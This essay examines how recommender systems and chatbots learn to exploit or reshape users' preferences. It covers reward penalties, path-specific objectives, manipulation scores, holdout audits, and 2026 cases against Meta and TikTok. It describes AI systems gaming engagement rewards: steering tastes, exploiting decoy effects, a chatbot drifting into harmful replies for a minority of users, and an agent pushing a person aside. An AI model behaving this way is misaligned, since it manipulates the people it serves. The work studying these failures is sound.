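Meta trained its assistant on heart reactions with a penalty for diverging from the original model, and the assistant still learned to say goodbye too often. A limit on the average divergence can also miss a drastic change that affects few people. Suppose a chatbot goes from giving harmful replies 1% of the time to 99%, but only with 2% of its users. The average divergence is 0.09, about the same as if it opened 71% of its replies to all users with a greeting instead of 50%. A separate limit for each user would catch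 this, because the divergence for the affected users is 4.5.

The method also assumes that the old policy is trustworthy. If that policy came from years of training on clicks, staying close to it preserves any harmful behaviour it learned.

### Withholding credit for changing the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove an agent's incentive to change people. They call a part of the world, such as someone's political beliefs, *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate.

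The designers first decide which things are delicate, such as the user's tastes. They then choose a default, such as a recommender they trust, and estimate how the delicate things would develop under it. Finally, they score each action by the reward it would bring if those things developed that way, regardless of the action's actual effect on them. In a causal influence diagram, this cuts the path from the decision through the user's tastes to the reward.

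In the livestream example, the designers could treat the viewer's taste as delicate and assume that it would otherwise have stayed the same. Livestreams would then earn 0.4 in every period, because the score would not count her growing taste for them. Showing her what she already likes earns 0.5, so steering her towards livestreams scores lower over every horizon.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1, and the short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and score actions as though the person stays put, pushing earns no extra reward and the agent takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. A feed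 trained this way could likewise respond when a viewer took up chess on her own. It would also exploit a taste it had created by accident, just as the agent takes the short path after accidentally pushing someone in.

Three defaults slowed the change in readers' tastes on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, compared with ordinary training. The first simulated how tastes would develop under a random recommender, the second assumed that each reader's favourite topic would slowly gain appeal, and the third froze tastes at their starting point. None of them meaningfully reduced accuracy, and each added less than 15% to training time. The random-recommender default did slightly better than the other two, while context swapping helped only at first.

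Readers' tastes still drifted, because the simulation assumes that people grow more interested in whatever they see. An accurate feed often shows each reader the same topic, so it speeds up the drift even without an incentive to do so. The method is therefore safe only if such side effects are unlikely to do harm, a property Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They say it seems hard to prove, and give the example of someone for whom the most interesting content, given their current views, also happens to be radicalising.

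The score is also hard to calculate for real people. It depends on how long a viewer would watch if the feed showed livestreams but her tastes developed as though it hadn't, and no experiment can put her in both situations. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone can't identify these effects beyond a single step, so designers need further assumptions or a simulator.

Somebody must also decide what counts as delicate. The news simulation classed readers' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the site, on the grounds that a site may fairly build loyalty through good service. Anyone worried about compulsive use might disagree, since compulsive readers also keep coming back.

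### Penalising the change itself

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalise a preference shift whether or not the system had an incentive to cause it. They train a model on records of what a recommender offered people and what those people chose, so that it can estimate people's preferences and predict how they will change. They use the model to simulate the same people under a new policy before its release, then compare the predicted changes with "safe shifts", which are changes the designers are willing to trust.

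There are two safe shifts in the paper. In one, the user keeps her initial preferences. In the other, her preferences develop as they would with a random feed, which Carroll and colleagues call "natural preference shifts". The new reward is

r(now) + ν₁ r(initial) + ν₂ r(random feed)

where each r measures how engaging the user's chosen item is according to one set of preferences, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. A policy that changes what she likes can do well on the first term but will tend to lose on the other two.

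They tested this on simulated users, with both weights set to 1. Higher totals are better:

| Policy | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
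| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon policy got the most engagement by driving users towards one set of preferences. Shortening the horizon weakened this push but did not prevent it.

Carroll and colleagues say the penalty reduces engagement slightly, but it reduced the long-horizon policy's engagement by 30%. Few companies that celebrate gains of 0.1% would voluntarily accept such a loss. The loss could be much smaller on a real platform, because the researchers designed the simulation so that changing users' preferences would increase engagement. Users whose preferences fell in either of two regions chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage.

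A real company can't see its users' preferences, so the team also trained policies using only the model's estimates. The penalised policy still did far better on the true total, 15.52 against 3.36. The model's estimates ranked the two policies correctly, but they put the unpenalised policy's total at 7.17, more than double the true figure, which made a harmful policy look much safer than it was.

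The penalty also has to be large enough. Suppose that in the livestream example both safe shifts leave the viewer's taste as it was. Once she likes livestreams, showing them earns 0.9 by her current taste and 0.4 by the taste she would have had under each safe shift, or 1.7 in total with both weights at 1. Serving her original taste would have earned 0.5 by each of the three, or 1.5, so the feed would still gain in the long run by steering her. Steering earns less only if the two weights add up to more than 4. Path-specific objectives avoid the problem by completely removing the credit for steering, but they don't address accidental shifts, which the penalty covers.

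### Why the baseline is contestable

Initial preferences are an odd standard for a 13-year-old, whose interests should change by 16. They are also a poor standard for someone who joins a platform while depressed and mostly watches sad videos, because a feed that kept matching those preferences would keep her watching sad videos.

A random feed isn't neutral either, because it depends on what people upload. If a third of the videos on a site promoted gambling, developing an interest in gambling might count as natural. Carroll and colleagues would prefer to know how people's preferences would develop if they could see and consider all the available content. Nobody can collect data on such people, so the researchers use the random feed as a substitute.

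*To Recommend or Not* (2022) discusses the same difficulty in measuring how recommenders affect society. Measuring this requires a credible picture of a world without them. Someone without YouTube's recommendations might use its search box, ask friends, or open TikTok. Each alternative gives a different baseline, so the same feed could look harmful compared with one and helpful compared with another.

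Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary training already favours some versions of a person over others, so leaving out the baseline doesn't avoid that choice.

### Telling understanding from manipulation

A recommender can raise clicks by learning what people like or by exploiting the way they choose. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, built a test to distinguish the two. They first show a simulated user each item on its own and record how likely she is to click, which identifies her favourites. They then let a trained recommender choose and order the items, and measure her clicks and the share that go to her favourites. If clicks rise and that share falls, they call it manipulation.

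One example uses the *decoy effect*, in which an option looks better next to a similar but worse one. A traveller can choose a fast, expensive journey, a slow, cheap one, or a decoy that is both slower and more expensive than the cheap one. She likes the fast option best when she sees each on its own. Listing the cheap option and its decoy first raises the average click rate from 25.6% to 26.4%, but the fast option's share of clicks falls from 50% to 24%. An A/B test that counted clicks would favour this order.

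The researchers combine the two changes in a *manipulation score*,

exp[(F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F) + (C − C₀)/(C₀ + C)]

where F is the favourites' share of clicks, C is the click rate, and the zeros mark the values for a list in order of the user's own preferences. Either fraction counts as zero if it is negative, so a score of 1 means no manipulation by this measure. The decoy list scores about 1.44.

They also used simulated users modelled on real search records:

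| How the list was ordered | Click rate | Share of clicks on favourites | Manipulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the user's initial preferences | 19.6% | 83.8% | 1.00 |
| By DeepFM, which scores items separately | 20.1% | 74.7% | 1.12 |
| By SetRank, which considers the whole list | 20.3% | 72.9% | 1.14 |
| For the most clicks possible | 23.2% | 55.0% | 1.38 |

The two trained rankers stayed much closer to the first ordering than to the last, and they became more manipulative as more of their training data came from manipulative lists. An ordinary supervised model can therefore learn exploitation from an older system's logs. Filtering the logs might help, but when Williams and colleagues tried filters on chatbots, subtler harm got through.

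The published version, *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024), concludes only that a high click rate "does not necessarily mean" a better understanding of what users initially wanted. That caution is sensible, because a click on something other than a favourite may be a welcome discovery. The preprint also concludes that "real users can also be heavily manipulated", but its users were simulated by models fitted to real people's records. A company could try the method on real people by showing some of them pages with only one item, although doing this often would annoy them.

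### How an average hides harm to 2% of users

Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises satisfaction by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale for 98% of its users and lowers it by 3 points for the other 2%. The average change is

0.98 × 0.1 − 0.02 × 3 = +0.038

so the test counts the new version as an improvement. A larger test makes the company more confident in the average but doesn't reveal the harm. If the people it harmed quit before the survey, the result looks even better, because the average gain among those who remain is 0.1.

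Breaking results down by subgroup can reveal the problem, but only if the company has some idea of who is vulnerable. If 20% of the people in a flagged group are harmed, the group's average falls by 0.52 points, which is easy to see. If only 3% are harmed, the average still rises slightly. With these numbers, the average falls only when more than 3.2% of the group are harmed.

Flagging people may require a company to infer who is under 18, depressed or in debt. Many users would consider this intrusive, and a feed could use the same information to target them. Checking a hundred subgroups will also produce about five false alarms at the usual 5% threshold, even if the new version harms nobody.

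A company that doesn't know which users to flag can look at the worst outcomes instead of the average. If 5% of users rate the old version 2 or below and 7% rate the new one that low, something has gone wrong for a minority of users. The company would then have to read those users' conversations to find out what.

### Holding some users back, and asking again later

A *holdout group* is a random set of users who keep the old version after everyone else gets the new one. A company can use it to look for effects that take longer to appear than a normal A/B test lasts. Suppose a new feed raises the share of people who quit each year from 10% to 12%. With 10,000 people in each group, about 20 would quit in the first week with the old feed and about 25 with the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. After a year, the totals would be about 1,000 and 1,200, a difference that is unlikely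 to be chance.

The company has to maintain old software for this group, whose members may miss out on real improvements. The comparison also misses anything that affects both groups, such as publishers writing angrier posts in response to the new feed.

If a company compares a holdout group with users of the new feed only on visits and minutes, a year of data can show that the feed keeps people using it, but not whether they are glad they do. The company could also ask random members of both groups, a week or a month later, whether their time was well spent or whether they regret acting on the advice they received. If minutes keep rising from version to version while these later judgements get worse, the system may be exploiting its users.

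Later judgements, like the ratings of Claude's conversations, can miss harm when the system has changed what people believe. Researchers therefore also need to measure beliefs in both groups before and after they change the feedback loop.

### Audits from outside

Outsiders usually can't assign a platform's users to holdout groups, so they test its recommendations instead. Amnesty International did this with TikTok's "For You" feed. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) reports that Amnesty documented in two major studies how the feed can draw children who engage with videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. The studies show that this can happen to some children, but not how many real users it affects.

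Auditors can also analyse public records. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examines whether Amazon's book recommendations made it harder over time for people to change their preferences, using a measure called "Barrier-to-Exit". The theory is that users whose tastes don't change are more predictable and so more profitable. But outsiders have only a biased fraction of the data the recommender uses, and readers may also become more set in their tastes for reasons unrelated to the recommendations.

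An auditor with access to the company's records could detect exploitation much better by checking subgroup results, holdout comparisons and the reward. Companies have little reason to allow this unless somebody makes them.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for Instagram and YouTube, and had failed to warn users of the risks. The case concerned a young woman who says she became addicted to the platforms as a child. The award was $6 million, according to Scientific American (2026). A Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July and YouTube followed within days, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*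 (2026).

The jury decided whether two companies were liable for harm to one person, which is a legal judgment rather than a scientific finding. It couldn't see how she would have fared with a plainer app, and it didn't estimate how often such harm happens or how much a learned ranking adds to it. Scientific American also cites evidence that young people who use social media in moderation score higher on overall wellbeing than non-users, though this doesn't show that moderate use is the cause.

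### Meta's settlement with the states

On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states that it had deliberately designed features to addict children. The deal ended a trial in Oakland, California, a week after it began and before Mark Zuckerberg could testify (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The sum is about 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue, or about a month's worth. ABC News' *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026) gives the totals as $18 billion and 48 states.

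Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* notes that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers has since approved the proposed settlement.

The terms cover users under 18 on Facebook and Instagram. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) lists most of them, the Illinois Attorney General describes the forced pauses, and Orlando Weekly gives the hours for notifications:

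| Term | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Two hours a day across both apps, unless a parent lifts the limit | How long the software can act |
| No access from midnight to 6 a.m. by default | When it can act |
| Forced pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes | How long it can act without a break |
| Notifications muted from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. by default, with limits at night | Which actions it can take |
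| Hidden like counts | What the user sees |
| The option of a feed that isn't personalised | The policy, for those who choose it |

Nearly all of these terms restrict actions, and none changes the objective by specifying what Meta's ranking should maximise. Meta could keep training its feed to increase watch time, as long as the feed stopped after two hours. A notification system that learns when people respond could likewise learn to send messages just after 3 p.m.

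Restrictions can still weaken the incentive to exploit. If a teenager would otherwise spend three hours a day on the apps, Meta gains nothing from a more gripping feed that would have raised this to four, because use stops at two hours either way. But Meta has as much reason as before to make the feed more gripping for someone who spends 40 minutes a day. The pauses might help both users by giving someone scrolling on impulse a moment to decide whether to continue.

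Hiding like counts removes one of the rewards in Seymour's gambling comparison, but the software can still use likes as its own reward.

The optional feed comes closest to changing what the system optimises, since a teenager who chooses it no longer gets a ranking fitted to her own behaviour. But a feed that shows everyone the same posts can still put the most clicked ones first. Making the feed optional also limits its effect, because few people change a default.

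Part of the agreement depends on what Meta's rivals do. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, arguing that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app "simply move to another". This argument suits Meta's interests, but the adults in the 2020 chronological-feed experiment did use TikTok and YouTube more.

Meta must also submit its platforms to independent auditing, according to News From The States. An auditor will learn little about exploitation just by confirming that the apps close after two hours, but could learn much more if able to compare the ranking system's reward with teenagers' later judgements.

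### The EU's case against TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their systems create and take effective measures to reduce them. The European Commission, which enforces the Act, has issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026 (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The first, in February, concerned addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and the highly personalised recommender. The second, in July, concerned the protection of minors, and the third, on 6 November, concerned the "rabbit holes" in the For You feed.

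According to the February findings, endlessly rewarding users with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The November findings concern the feedback loop itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

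Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that, according to European officials, this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The November findings aren't final either, and TikTok can review the evidence and respond. If the final decision goes against it, TikTok could be fined up to 6% of global annual revenue. The maximum would be about $11 billion if its parent company, ByteDance, reached the $186 billion in revenue it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

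The EU's case could lead to a change of objective or only to new restrictions, because the law requires effective measures without prescribing them. TikTok could restrict the feed's actions by limiting how many videos about sadness it shows in a row. It could also change the reward by no longer counting time spent on such videos as a success. Dittmer argues that lasting reform needs binding rules instead of quick fixes.

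Path-specific objectives wouldn't necessarily prevent these rabbit holes. A feed can fill up with sad videos because a teenager already watches them, even if the system isn't rewarded for making her sadder. If the designers used her existing tastes as a fixed baseline, the feed would have no incentive to change her and would keep showing her the same videos.
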